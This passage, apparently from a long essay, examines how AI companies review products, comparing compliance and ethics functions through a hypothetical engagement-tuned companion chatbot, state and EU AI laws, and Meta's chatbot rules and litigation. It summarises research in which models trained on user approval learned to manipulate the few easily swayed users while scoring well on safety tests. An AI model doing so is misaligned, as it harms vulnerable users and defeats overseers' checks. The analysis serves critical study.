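The survey is correlational, and the same employees described both the programme and its results. Employees who trust their employer may well call its programme values-based and also notice less wrongdoing, so trust could explain both answers. The results also concern employees' conduct, not harm to customers, and the companies were not building AI. Still, compliance was linked to some good results in the survey, and to harmful ones only when employees believed that its purpose was to protect their bosses, a finding that is relevant to AI companies.

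### What a company lets itself learn

Wright and colleagues use the term "deliberate ignorance" for an organisation's choice not to learn something that could expose it to legal trouble. At the chatbot company, a lawyer might advise against surveying heavy users, because evidence that they had become lonelier could later be used in a lawsuit. The company would then never review the ethical question.

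In September 2025, *The Washington Post* reported that current and former Meta employees had given Congress documents about the company's research on children in virtual reality. They alleged that after a leak of internal research in 2021, Meta's lawyers began to screen, edit and sometimes block studies of young people's safety, and advised researchers to handle sensitive work in ways that would keep it legally confidential. Two former researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, then testified before a Senate subcommittee.

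In a disputed episode in Germany, Sattizahn said, a teenager told researchers that adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother, who was under ten, in virtual reality. Sattizahn said a manager then ordered the researchers to delete the recording and the written record of the claim. Meta said that privacy law requires companies to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. If both accounts are accurate, the company answered a real compliance question about whether it could keep the recording, but lost evidence on the ethical question of whether young children were safe. It could have deleted the child's personal details and still recorded that researchers had heard of such an incident.

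Meta denied suppressing research. A spokesman said the allegations rested on a few examples stitched together to fit a false narrative. He said that since the start of 2022 the company had approved nearly 180 studies in its virtual-reality division on social issues, including young people's safety and well-being.

The episode involved a virtual-reality service, not an AI model, so it is not direct evidence of how Meta reviews its chatbots. It is useful because it concerns the stage before review, when a company decides what to find out. American children's privacy law gives companies a reason to be careful at that stage, since the operator of a general-audience service takes on extra duties once it actually knows that a user is under 13. The count of nearly 180 approved studies does not settle the dispute, because it leaves out any studies the lawyers refused and does not show what they changed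 in the approved ones. A list of the studies researchers proposed, with the lawyers' changes marked, would be much better evidence for either side.

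## The case for putting compliance in charge

Defenders of putting compliance in charge argue that a company should give ethical questions to people who can enforce an answer, even if those people ask narrower questions than an ethicist would. A lawyer who can stop a study can often stop a launch too, and few ethics staff can do either. Defenders also argue that legal duties last, that elected legislators have a better right than a company's staff to settle disputes about values, and that outsiders can check whether a company has followed a written rule.

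### Power inside the company

Ahlawat and colleagues found that preparing for regulation was the most effective way for ethics staff to change what product teams did. Half of their 26 participants described taking guidance from legal and policy staff and setting priorities by regulatory risk. One recommended using the legal department as an arbitrator, because a single lawyer who says regulation requires something will override "any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement." This participant had experience working without such backing, and was volunteering to continue some of the work of a senior ethics employee whom the company had laid off.

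In *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (2024), Wang, Datta and Dickerson asked what had persuaded companies to put more into responsible AI. They interviewed 16 people in mid-2023, from 13 companies in fields that included finance, healthcare and manufacturing. Every participant mentioned fear of bad publicity, and nearly all mentioned legal compliance. One said a company could be liable for billions of dollars. Another said even a weak lawsuit can do damage if it reaches discovery, when a company must hand over internal documents.

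Companies also respond to laws that don't exist yet. A participant in finance told Wang and colleagues that their company already followed much stricter rules than the current ones, in case the law changed. Another said companies that don't act voluntarily are likely to face stricter requirements. Deng and colleagues' review likewise found that the prospect of regulation leads companies to write internal policies, create specialist posts and spend money before anyone can enforce a new rule. They also found that European practitioners were consistently more aware of responsible AI than others, and often traced this to EU law.

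All of this evidence comes from practitioners' accounts, and neither interview study compared companies before and after a law took effect. Two of the three researchers in the 2024 study worked for a company in the responsible AI business, which may benefit when other companies take responsible AI more seriously. Still, ethics specialists have little reason to credit lawyers for the specialists' own successes, and the two studies agree even though they recruited from different industries.

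### Duties that outlast an executive

An ethics team that depends on a sympathetic executive can disappear when the executive leaves. One participant told Ahlawat and colleagues that such a team's work "really can be wiped out overnight", and several participants lost their jobs before or after their interviews. Support can also begin by accident, as when one chief executive in the study by Wang and colleagues took an interest after attending an academic conference. Participants in that study said responsible AI work grew when the economy was strong and shrank when it was weak.

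A legal duty still applies when the chief executive changes or a recession begins. Meta was free to break up its responsibility teams, but under its agreement with the Federal Trade Commission it could not simply stop its privacy reviews.

### Contested values and written rules

Suppose the ethics reviewer at the imaginary chatbot company decides that no adult should talk to the chatbot for more than two hours a day. Many users would object, and some would say that talking to it is the best part of their day. The reviewer is an unelected employee of a private company, so users can't vote them out as they could a legislator who passed a foolish limit.

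Product teams already resent this kind of authority. According to Ahlawat and colleagues, some told ethics staff not to tell them "what's right on our platform". Nine participants in the same study seemed to think their main job was to supply good analysis, and that they lacked the background to make the final decision on a trade-off.

California's legislators considered restricting rewards for longer chatbot use, then dropped the clause. A defender of compliance would argue that this was a decision, and that a compliance officer who lets a company keep such rewards in its design is respecting it.

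Written rules also make it easier for two reviewers to reach the same answer and for an outsider to check it. A participant told Wang and colleagues that without such rules, companies compete to look responsible about advanced AI while "no one agrees on what's enough." Even New York City's weak law on hiring tools gave state auditors a standard for checking the city's own reviews.

### Privacy officers who gained influence

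The best evidence that a compliance office can grow beyond checking legal requirements comes from privacy. Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed American chief privacy officers whom their peers had named as leaders for *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*. American privacy law looked weak and incomplete on paper, yet the field had begun to move beyond notices and consent forms towards considering whether a use of data would violate customers' expectations. Bamberger and Mulligan attributed this shift to outside pressures, including the Federal Trade Commission, privacy advocates and the press, and to the growth of the privacy profession.

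They later extended the work to Germany, France, Spain and the United Kingdom, with more than 100 interviews in all. In a conversation with the law professor Daniel Solove, they described what influential privacy officers had in common. These officers had access to the board and senior managers, and held high-status jobs in which they dealt with regulators, campaigners and other outsiders and brought their concerns back into the company. They also had privacy specialists working inside the business units, where products took shape.

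Their main example is Yahoo. In 2004, it gave the Chinese authorities information identifying Shi Tao, a dissident journalist, who then went to prison. Several years later, the company fought the National Security Agency's demands for customer data in a secret American court. Bamberger and Mulligan say that the law on the books had not changed in between. Yahoo, however, had given its privacy and law-enforcement staff more power and money and started a programme on business and human rights. The comparison is suggestive, but the demands came from different governments, and a company has a better chance of contesting an order in an American court than in a Chinese one. Public anger over the first case may also have changed executives' minds directly.

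Bamberger and Mulligan's research is also limited because they chose to study leaders, so it describes what a privacy office can achieve rather than what most do. The engineers Waldman interviewed had seen little sign of such influence.

Their results also support the case for compliance less than its defenders might hope. According to the publisher's summary of Bamberger and Mulligan's *Privacy on the Ground*, practices were strongest in Germany and the United States, where regulation was more ambiguous, while companies in France and Spain, which had more detailed rules, tended towards compliance processes. *Privacy in Europe* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2013) discusses how a "compliance mentality" in Spanish companies frustrated attempts to make privacy part of the business. Bamberger and Mulligan told Solove that a company should not confine privacy to a single compliance unit. The privacy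 officers they admired used legal pressure to do a broader job than checking legal duties.

### What current laws require inside a company

Some laws require a company to publish or document something, while others require it to change a product or keep it off the market. For example, a law might require a chatbot company to post its crisis protocol. If the law also specifies how the chatbot must respond to a suicidal user, the company's compliance office can insist on a different design.

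California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mostly creates duties to publish and report. Its main provisions apply to companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each of these companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk (Counsel Stack, *California § 22757.12*, 2025). The framework has to explain how the company sets danger thresholds, applies mitigations, considers those mitigations when deciding whether to release a model, and makes sure its staff follow the process. The company must also give staff who work on these risks an anonymous way to report concerns.

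California's frontier AI law requires the developers it covers to tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days, or sooner if there is imminent danger, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Violations can cost up to $1 million each.

The statute sets no threshold of its own and prescribes no particular mitigation, but it has some force over products because companies must "comply with" their own frameworks. If a company promises in its framework to hold back a model until a safeguard passes a test, breaking that promise is a violation. A compliance officer can say no to a launch by citing the company's own document. The weakness is that the company writes the document, so a cautious lawyer may advise it to promise little. The company can also rewrite the document, as long as it publishes any material change and the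 reason for it within 30 days.

New York legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which was the bill's clearest requirement to withhold a product. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but objected that it was not specific enough, and that legislators then rewrote it to match California's law more closely. The rewritten act takes effect on 1 January 2027 without the ban.

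Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, goes further on checking by requiring large frontier developers to have independent audits every year from 2028. California had considered requiring audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement from SB 53 to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. An auditor can find out whether a company keeps its promises, but the company still decides what to promise.

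The EU AI Act also requires companies to change their products. Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness, must design them to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights as far as technically feasible. They must test each system before selling it and build it so that a person can oversee it. They must also keep technical documentation and run a quality management system that sets out which managers and staff are responsible for what. However, legislators have postponed these duties until December 2027 for most such systems, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

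Other parts of the Act already apply. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks. The Act also bans AI that exploits people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation, if it distorts their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. Companion chatbots are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the imaginary company would probably escape the design duties. Its lawyers would still have to consider the ban, and they could dispute whether loneliness counts as a social situation.

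### Where legal power stops

A lawyer's "no" is powerful because a legal duty backs it, so it is weakest on questions that no law covers. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. New York's law has a similar focus, and Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts it with most state AI laws and proposals, which deal with bias, discrimination or deception. These frontier laws would not help anyone at the chatbot company who wanted to stop the reply to "goodnight". The new state laws on children's chatbots might help, but only for younger users.

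Coverage is uneven even for familiar concerns. A participant in the study by Wang and colleagues found it easy to get support for privacy assessments and bias tests, but accountability, transparency and effects on workers were "murkier".

Legal caution can also obstruct ethics work. Five of the 16 participants described real or imagined regulatory pressure that had got in the way. People at one company were unsure whether looking for a problem might create legal risk. Another participant saw a reason not to go beyond current law, since a future rule might conflict with what the company had built. A third had worked around a restriction on using gender by collecting pronouns instead. A more powerful compliance office could make these problems worse, because it could block research as well as launches.

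Legal duties outlast executives, but legislators change them too, sometimes before they take effect. New York's amendments cut the RAISE Act's maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The EU postponed its design duties for high-risk systems, which gives companies more time to sell those systems without meeting them. Legislators also act late. People had been using companion chatbots for years before California passed its first law on them in 2025.

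The argument from legitimacy is strongest where a legislature has chosen a rule. Legislators may drop a clause because they think the harm is unproven, run out of time or give way to lobbying, and none of these means they approved of what the clause would have stopped. Somebody at the company still has to choose the chatbot's training target, and neither the ethics reviewer nor the product manager who chose minutes of use has a democratic mandate. Legitimacy is therefore a good reason for a company to obey the law, but the company still has to think about the questions the law leaves open.

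Another weakness of written rules is that procedures are the easiest thing to write down and check. An auditor can quickly confirm that a risk framework exists and that someone signed it. Ahlawat and colleagues observe that most current policy emphasises procedures and measurements and leaves companies to decide what to do about the results. Rules that apply everywhere can also waste effort. One participant in Wang and colleagues' study warned that a blanket requirement causes confusion in cases it doesn't suit, and another warned that more regulation of low-risk products could add work for little benefit.

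### The reply that these faults call for better law

A defender of compliance can accept most of these criticisms and blame the statutes. Legislators can extend a law that covers too few harms, and they can require results where a law now requires only paperwork. The EU's AI Act already addresses part of the problem faced by the lender in the earlier example, because it allows companies, under strict conditions, to use sensitive data such as ethnicity to find and correct bias in high-risk systems.

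Legislators can also write laws that are easier to update. Deng and colleagues point to the AI Act's annexes, which the European Commission can amend without a new statute. New York has given rule-making power to a new state office (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Deng and colleagues also recommend that regulators make companies justify their trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they found. Companies would find it harder to meet those requirements by filling in a form.

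Researchers disagree about how precise such laws should be. Ahlawat and colleagues want specific standards for accuracy, fairness and explainability in sensitive fields, whereas Bamberger and Mulligan found the strongest privacy practices under vaguer rules. The five countries Bamberger and Mulligan compared differ in many other ways, so their study can't isolate the effect of precision. Both views are plausible if the regulator's behaviour matters more than the law's wording. New York City's hiring law had neither precise wording nor an active regulator.

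Better laws would address many of the critics' complaints, but they can't help a product team that has to choose a training target this month. Legislators should probably also leave some questions alone. A statute could require a chatbot to let users end a conversation, but it could hardly specify how warmly the chatbot should talk to a man whose wife has just died. Someone at the company has to decide that, and the decision matters to the man even if it falls outside everyone's legal duties.

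### What a compliance office would need

A compliance office could handle ethical questions well if the company changed the office's powers and job. At present, a lawyer wins an argument by showing that regulation requires something. The office would need the power to stop a lawful release that would probably harm users. The board could grant that power and require any executive who overrules the office to record the reasons.

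The office would also need to hear about products early, without sitting in on every project. A participant at a financial company told Wang and colleagues that about 80% of the models its staff worked on never reached the public, so reviewers could not join them all at the start. The company could instead notify the office when a team chooses its measure of success or gets a budget to build a product. At the chatbot company, the question about minutes would have come up when the team chose its measure of success.

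The company would have to extend the compliance office's responsibilities beyond legal risk, and change its budget and appraisals as well as its title. If managers judge the office only by fines avoided, its staff will sensibly spend their time avoiding fines. The office would also need people who can study users or test a model. The lawyers who defend the company against claims should not decide which studies of harm go ahead.

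Even with a veto, the office would do much of its work by negotiating. One participant in the study by Wang and colleagues used "time-boxes", in which a team agreed to delay a release for a fixed number of weeks to do responsible AI work. Another offered less compliance paperwork to teams that could show they had already dealt with the concerns. Both methods reward effort, so the office would still have to check whether the product had improved.

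Ahlawat and colleagues suggest counting how often an update exceeds a limit on bias and the company approves it anyway. A company could also count the lawful features that its compliance office has asked a product team to change. Google's reviewers would have had at least one such change to report from their time in the compliance office, the limit on Bard's use of personal pronouns. An office that has requested no such changes after several years is probably still answering only compliance questions.

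## How the timing and scope of review affect a design

Even a reviewer with the power to demand changes can only ask for those the product team is able to make. As a product takes shape, the most far-reaching changes become the most expensive, so an ethical concern raised late usually leads to a smaller change. The changes a reviewer proposes also depend on the scope of the review. A reviewer assigned to check a chatbot's replies will probably propose changes to the replies, even if the problem began with the product's purpose.

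### Remedies at each stage

Suppose someone at the companion-chatbot company objects that the product keeps people talking when they want to go to bed. The table gives the most far-reaching remedy the company could still adopt without undoing much work.

| When the objection comes | Remedy | In the companion chatbot | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of problem | A different purpose | Aim for conversations that users are glad of a week later | Nothing, because the team has built nothing |
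| Data | Different data | Stop marking long conversations as good | The purpose |
| Training | A different training goal | Reward replies that let users leave | The purpose and the data |
| Evaluation | An output filter | Block any question sent in reply to "goodnight" | The purpose, the data and the model |
| Launch review | A warning | Tell users that the company tuned the chatbot for long sessions | The behaviour itself |
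| After launch | Withdrawal | Switch off the feature or the whole product | Harm already done, and some users' dependence |

The company can revisit decisions higher in the table after launch, but by then its subscribers and investors expect the old purpose, and its sales forecast is based on it.

Even at the start of a project, the people who build a product may have little say over its purpose. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) surveyed 130 AI practitioners and interviewed ten of them for *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*. Nearly all ten said that their own management, or a customer's, had given them the objective. *Making the Right Thing* (2025) recommends that teams compare several product ideas before committing to one, and judge the ethics of each alongside its commercial prospects. That would help only if someone involved in the comparison could reject the idea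 management prefers.

How hard it is to change a training goal depends partly on how engineers have built it in. In early 2023, Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with artificial friends and fictional characters, tuned a chatbot for engagement much as the imaginary company does. The company paper *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes the method. In one version, Chai labelled a reply as engaging if the user sent another message afterwards. It trained a second, smaller model on such labels to score replies. The chatbot then drafted several answers to each message, and the app sent the one with the highest score. Average conversation length rose by up to 70%, and user retention by more than 30%.

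The chatbot stayed the same, so Chai could have dropped the preference for long conversations by switching off the scoring model. The researchers planned to train the chatbot with the scores next. After that, dropping the preference would have required retraining the chatbot or going back to an older version.

Further training may not remove harmful behaviour, either. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to win approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, a model learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. Adding safety training reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, but it improved the models' scores on safety tests. Removing problematic conversations from the training data worked better, though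 it sometimes produced subtler manipulation. The experiment used small models from 2024 and no real people, so it can't show how often this happens in products. But it suggests that the chatbot company should change what it rewards before trying to correct the effects.

### Filters in place of deeper changes

Several participants told Ahlawat and colleagues that companies use "band-aid" fixes to keep a launch on schedule. These fixes reduce the harm users see but leave its cause in the data or the model. One participant thought product teams would choose such a fix "9 times out of 10" when responsible AI staff were not involved.

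Before public demonstrations of its most important new products, one company introduced a company-wide blocklist, a list of content its systems must not accept or produce. The list broke other systems, which suggested to the researchers that nobody had tested it rigorously. As a hypothetical example, a list that stops a chatbot from discussing shooting might also disable a photography assistant.

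Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, compare this habit to film crews leaving mistakes for the editors to fix. In one example, an image generator drew mostly white men when users asked for a chief executive. The developer added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts, which made the pictures more varied but left the model's bias in place. They have a stake in the argument, since they study how training shapes models and want the field to do more such work, but their technical point is sound.

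A filter on questions after "goodnight" would have the same weakness. The chatbot could still say it will be lonely until morning, or it has been saving a surprise. If the company keeps training new versions on long conversations, those versions will learn from whatever got past the filter.

Filters can also protect the company while harming its users. For example, a block on identity terms can stop people from describing themselves. The company is unlikely to notice this harm, because a blocked reply can't cause a scandal and users seldom complain about an answer they never saw. Executives at one social media company similarly wanted to show less civic and political content of every kind, to keep users better entertained. An integrity team warned against this and tried to separate socially valuable content from the rest.

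### Concessions and measurements

An applied scientist told Ahlawat and colleagues about a dispute over a generative AI product. The ethics team wanted to restrict some sensitive inputs and outputs because people might misuse them. The product team saw the feature as exciting to sell and refused to reduce it at all, but offered to accept the ethics team's more cautious recommendations for other parts of the system.

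Such a compromise may prevent harm, but it can make a review look more successful than it was. If the chatbot company accepts nine recommendations about notices, privacy settings and the crisis protocol, but rejects the tenth, about long sessions, its records will show that it followed 90% of the advice.

The same applied scientist also gave the "9 times out of 10" estimate and the example of identity terms, and it was their team that had three months before a launch. Much of the most vivid evidence about weak mitigations therefore comes from one person at one company. Many more interviews support the broader finding that ethics staff have far more control over measuring harms than over reducing them.

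Measurement is easier to agree on because it doesn't require a product team to give anything up. One ethics team got its fairness metric built into the company's A/B testing platform, which compares the old and updated versions of a product on separate groups of users. A participant said that "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another." Many participants also said they knew little about how product teams made their final decisions, so the interviews are better evidence that mitigations fail than of why they fail.

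Measurements can also miss small groups. A global company may have hundreds of user groups to compare, too many for anyone to check for every model, so one team devised summary figures such as the variation between groups and the outliers. Even when a problem in a small group is visible, work on it is hard to justify, and ethics staff may worry about how that work will look in their appraisals.

An average can hide serious harm of this kind. In an invented example, a chatbot manipulates 2% of its users in half their conversations and never manipulates anyone else. If everyone talks to it equally often, it manipulates users in 1% of all conversations and passes a launch test that allows 2%. Standard tests might also miss the problem, because the manipulative models that Williams and colleagues trained often scored no worse than before on tests for flattery and toxic language.

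### What reviewers test and whom they ask

Reviewers' tools also steer them towards late remedies, because the tools mainly examine a model's outputs. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners have much less help with labelling data, exploring it before training, or choosing which of its features a model should use. With these tools, a reviewer can show that a model's outputs are biased but may be unable to say which earlier decision to change.

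Existing toolkits suit chatbots badly even at the output stage, because most of them test systems that sort things into categories. Practitioners in the review had trouble using them to assess emotional manipulation or an inappropriate tone, and wanted tests that cover whole conversations. *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions* (2026) supports their view. In its simulations, safety could decline as a relationship went on, and models were better at handling obvious dangers than at avoiding becoming a substitute for other people. A reviewer who reads one reply to "goodnight" will see a friendly question, though the hundredth such reply may be harmful.

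Users could tell a company about such effects, but companies mostly consult them late. In the survey by Kallina and colleagues, practitioners mostly consulted outsiders by testing prototypes (42%) or usability (41%). Eight of the ten interviewees said most of this consultation came late, and none had worked out a system's objective together with its users or other people it would affect.

Although 32% of respondents said their system affected people who did not use it, only 11% had involved any of them. Similarly, 28% said their system affected the general public, but only 4% had involved members of the public. The legal team helped to decide whom to consult in 35% of cases and an ethics owner in 14%. Most respondents came from a paid survey panel, so the exact percentages may not hold for large technology companies.

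At the chatbot company, a usability test would show whether people can find the crisis protocol, and testers might say they love the question after "goodnight". But the test would not include people who are affected by the chatbot without using it, such as the husband who lies awake while his wife types.

### Counting overridden warnings

Ahlawat and colleagues suggest counting the updates that ship despite breaching a limit on bias. In an invented example, a company tests 200 product updates in a quarter against a fairness threshold, the largest gap it will accept between groups of users. Thirty updates breach the threshold, and the company stops six and ships the other 24. It has overridden 80% of its warnings (24 ÷ 30).

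The override rate is useful because it shows how often a warning stopped an update, and a board or an auditor could follow it from one quarter to the next. A company that reports only that it tested all 200 updates for fairness does not say what it did about the results.

A review that lets through 80% of flagged cases may still be genuine. Airbnb, the home-rental company, used a similar system to catch updates that helped one team's figures but damaged another's. According to InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021), the system flagged about 25 experiments a month and the company stopped about five after review, so roughly 80% went ahead. Each flag called for the affected teams to look at the results together, and they may have had good reasons to let most of the experiments through. But Airbnb was protecting business measures such as revenue, and each measure had a team to defend it. Users who get worse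 results from a model have no such team, so their interests depend on whoever reviews the warning.

The rate also doesn't measure how bad the breaches were. Twenty-three of the 24 updates might have breached the threshold only slightly while the last one harmed thousands of people. It doesn't show whether the company repaired the six updates it stopped or dropped them. It also leaves out harms that have no threshold, such as loneliness.

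A company can even lower its override rate without changing what it ships. Suppose it loosens the threshold so that only ten of the same 30 updates breach it, including the six it stops. Four of the ten now ship despite a warning, so the override rate falls to 40%. Spotify advises teams to define their limits before they run an experiment, because afterwards they will explain away every bad result. An auditor would need to see the threshold's history as well as the override rate.

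### When a late filter is the right choice

Engineers have good reasons to use filters. *Position: No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training* (2026), a copyright paper critical of late fixes, acknowledges that filters are fairly cheap and that companies can update them quickly without retraining. If a chatbot starts giving dangerous medical advice, its users need a filter immediately, whatever the company later does about the model.

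Many companies also build on a model that someone else trained, so they can't choose different training data. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) found that developers in this position rewrite prompts, switch to another model or train the existing one further. An output filter may be one of the few remedies available to them.

Changes made earlier in development do not always work better. In *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report that removing harmful material from training data seems to work better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, than against simple ones, such as producing offensive text. They describe developers combining safeguards in training, in the product and after release, so that one can catch what another misses. Skilled attackers given ten attempts still got past safeguards about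 half the time.

The case for a late filter is strong when the harm is visible in a single reply. *RAIL Guard* (2026) tested a system that evaluates a model's answers and repairs the faulty ones, and it did much better than blocking an answer and trying again (96.9% against 49.1%). But fixing failures of transparency, accountability and inclusivity required changes to the system's architecture. Dependence on a companion chatbot is likely to be at least as hard to filter out, because each reply may be harmless on its own.

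The chatbot company could still sensibly install a filter this week to stop the chatbot from asking questions after a user says "goodnight", while it retrains the model on a better target. The filter would spare some users a late night, and the company could remove it if it caused problems. But a manager could just as easily remove it because average use had fallen, so the company should record why it installed the filter, who may switch it off, and when the new model is due.

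## Product launches where the record shows who decided what

In most interviews with ethics staff, the product is unnamed and the speaker doesn't know how the product team reached its decision. A few launches are better documented, because a court made the company hand over messages, a journalist obtained its rules, or the company explained itself in public. For these, an outsider can ask what people at the company knew and when, who reviewed the product, who decided to ship it, and what changed afterwards. The answers help distinguish three explanations that critics often treat as one: the ethical question came too late, it went to the compliance function, or an executive heard it and chose to go ahead.

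### Meta's rules for its chatbots

In August 2025, Reuters revealed an internal Meta rulebook called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Its more than 200 pages told staff and contractors which replies to treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. The Reuters story, which Global News published as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, quoted a rule that allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual." The chatbot could also praise a child's looks, but not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Other rules let Meta's assistant write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, or a false story about a living person if it added that the story was untrue.

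According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, and so had its chief ethicist. The approved rules still included the passage about children, which weakens the simplest version of the critics' charge, that an ethicist would have caught what lawyers missed.

Reuters did not report what the ethicist's approval involved. The ethicist may have approved the whole document without studying that passage, or may have discussed it and accepted it. Someone could also have added it later. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the examples erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies, and said Meta should never have allowed such conversations. If he is right, four kinds of reviewer missed the mistake, and their approval is poor evidence of what any of them believed about children and chatbots.

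The purpose of the rulebook may explain part of this. According to the rulebook, its standards did not necessarily reflect "ideal or even preferable" replies. Approvers therefore had to decide which replies were bad enough to forbid, not how a chatbot should treat a thirteen-year-old who flirts with it. Somebody had thought hard about individual replies. For example, if a user asked for a picture of Taylor Swift topless and covering herself with her hands, the suggested response was a picture of her holding an enormous fish.

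Ethics staff have described compliance offices narrowing questions in much the same way. At Meta, engineers, policy staff and an ethicist took part, so a company can evidently narrow an ethical question even when it doesn't leave the question to compliance.

Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor who studies how technology companies regulate speech, told Reuters that letting a user post troubling material differs from producing it. The law on this is unsettled, she said, but "morally, ethically and technically, it's clearly a different question." Meta has spent years deciding which of its users' posts to remove. It may have applied the same approach to its chatbots, treating text the company itself produced as if a user had posted it, though the published passages don't prove this.

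Meta removed the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters sent it questions. Stone said the company had not revised other passages that Reuters had pointed out, and Meta declined to release the new version. A letter from Senator Markey's office complained that Meta did not revise the rules until the Reuters report made them public. The change came slightly before the report, but outsiders prompted it in either case. The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* reports that the company later stopped its chatbots from discussing self-harm or romance with teenagers.

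### What Meta's safety staff said in 2024

The rulebook doesn't show who decided to give teenagers access to companion chatbots. Better evidence comes from a lawsuit that New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, filed against Meta in December 2023, shortly before the company released these chatbots. The case was about harm to children on Facebook and Instagram, but at a hearing in November 2025 the state won the right to include records about the chatbots, according to Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025).

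The state quoted some of these records in a filing that became public in January 2026. Reuters described them in a story published as DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026). The messages date from the first months of 2024, around the time of the release:

| Date | What the messages record |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | Ravi Sinha, head of child safety policy, writes that letting adults create romantic AI characters under 18 is neither advisable nor defensible. Antigone Davis, global head of safety, agrees that staff should push to block it |
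| February 2024 | An employee relays that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, wants to block explicit conversations for at least younger teenagers, and adults' romances with under-age characters |
| 20 February 2024 | A meeting summary records that Zuckerberg wants rules "less restrictive than proposed" and a message based on choice and non-censorship |
| March 2024 | Two employees write that Zuckerberg has rejected parental controls, and that staff are working on romantic chatbots that under-18s could use |

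In the March exchange, one employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off" but that leaders of the generative AI group had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg. Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global policy until early 2025, also thought the approach was unwise. He worried that sexual conversations could become teenagers' main use of the companions, and asked in an e-mail, "Is that really what we want these products to be known for".

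The state's lawyers chose these messages to win a case, and Stone accused them of "cherry-picking". Zuckerberg wrote none of the messages in the filing, so every statement about his wishes comes from other people. The employees in March may have misunderstood him, or the leaders of the generative AI group may have used his name to end an argument.

Stone defended Zuckerberg by saying that the documents show him directing staff to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users and to stop adults from creating under-age romantic characters. By Meta's own account, the chief executive therefore helped to set the product's limits in early 2024. The two sides agree on that, but they dispute how strict he wanted the limits to be.

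In April 2025, more than a year after those messages, *The Wall Street Journal* found that Meta's chatbots included overtly sexualised under-age characters and engaged in sexual role-play with users of all ages. If Zuckerberg had forbidden this, as Stone's defence suggests, Meta had failed to carry out its chief executive's instruction. The company's tests also point to weak controls. According to NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*, Damon McCoy, an expert witness in New Mexico's case, cited internal tests in which the chatbots broke Meta's content policies up to 67% of the time. That is the worst result, not the average, but a company that had seen it could not safely assume that its written rules were protecting users.

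The timing of Sinha's objection explains little of this. Sinha objected close to the release, when retraining a model might have been too slow, but neither adding parental controls nor keeping teenagers out requires retraining. Meta showed the latter in January 2026, when it removed teenagers' access to AI companions until a new version was ready.

The messages fit poorly with the second explanation, that the question went to the compliance function. Policy and safety staff raised the ethical question and pressed for stricter limits. The concern about an "inevitable societal backlash" in Clegg's e-mail led him to the same conclusion as the child-safety staff, even though he ran the kind of office that critics expect to put the company's image first. The evidence is second-hand, but an executive decision best explains teenagers' access and the missing parental controls. The rulebook needs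 a different explanation, because so many kinds of staff had approved it.

### The New Mexico judgment

New Mexico's case against Meta went to trial in two parts. In March 2026, a jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer-protection law 75,000 times and set civil penalties of $375 million. In August, the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) held that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the health and safety of the community. Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay another $567 million into a fund, mostly for treating young people. Both sums concern the two social networks as a whole, not Meta's chatbot rules in particular.

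Judge Biedscheid dealt with the chatbots briefly. Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, had testified about how adults and adolescents could misuse them for sexualised conversations. Biedscheid observed that Meta had spent much of the trial explaining how often teenagers get around its age checks and other safety tools, yet expressed "exasperated surprise" that people were not using the chatbots as instructed. He found that Meta should have foreseen such misuse.

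That finding is relevant to the defence that nobody can predict what a new technology will do. The judge thought Meta could have foreseen the problem because it knew from years of experience that teenagers lie about their age and test limits, even if it did not know what a particular chatbot would say to a particular child. But he was deciding what a company should have expected, and in his remarks on chatbots he did not address which Meta employees had approved what.

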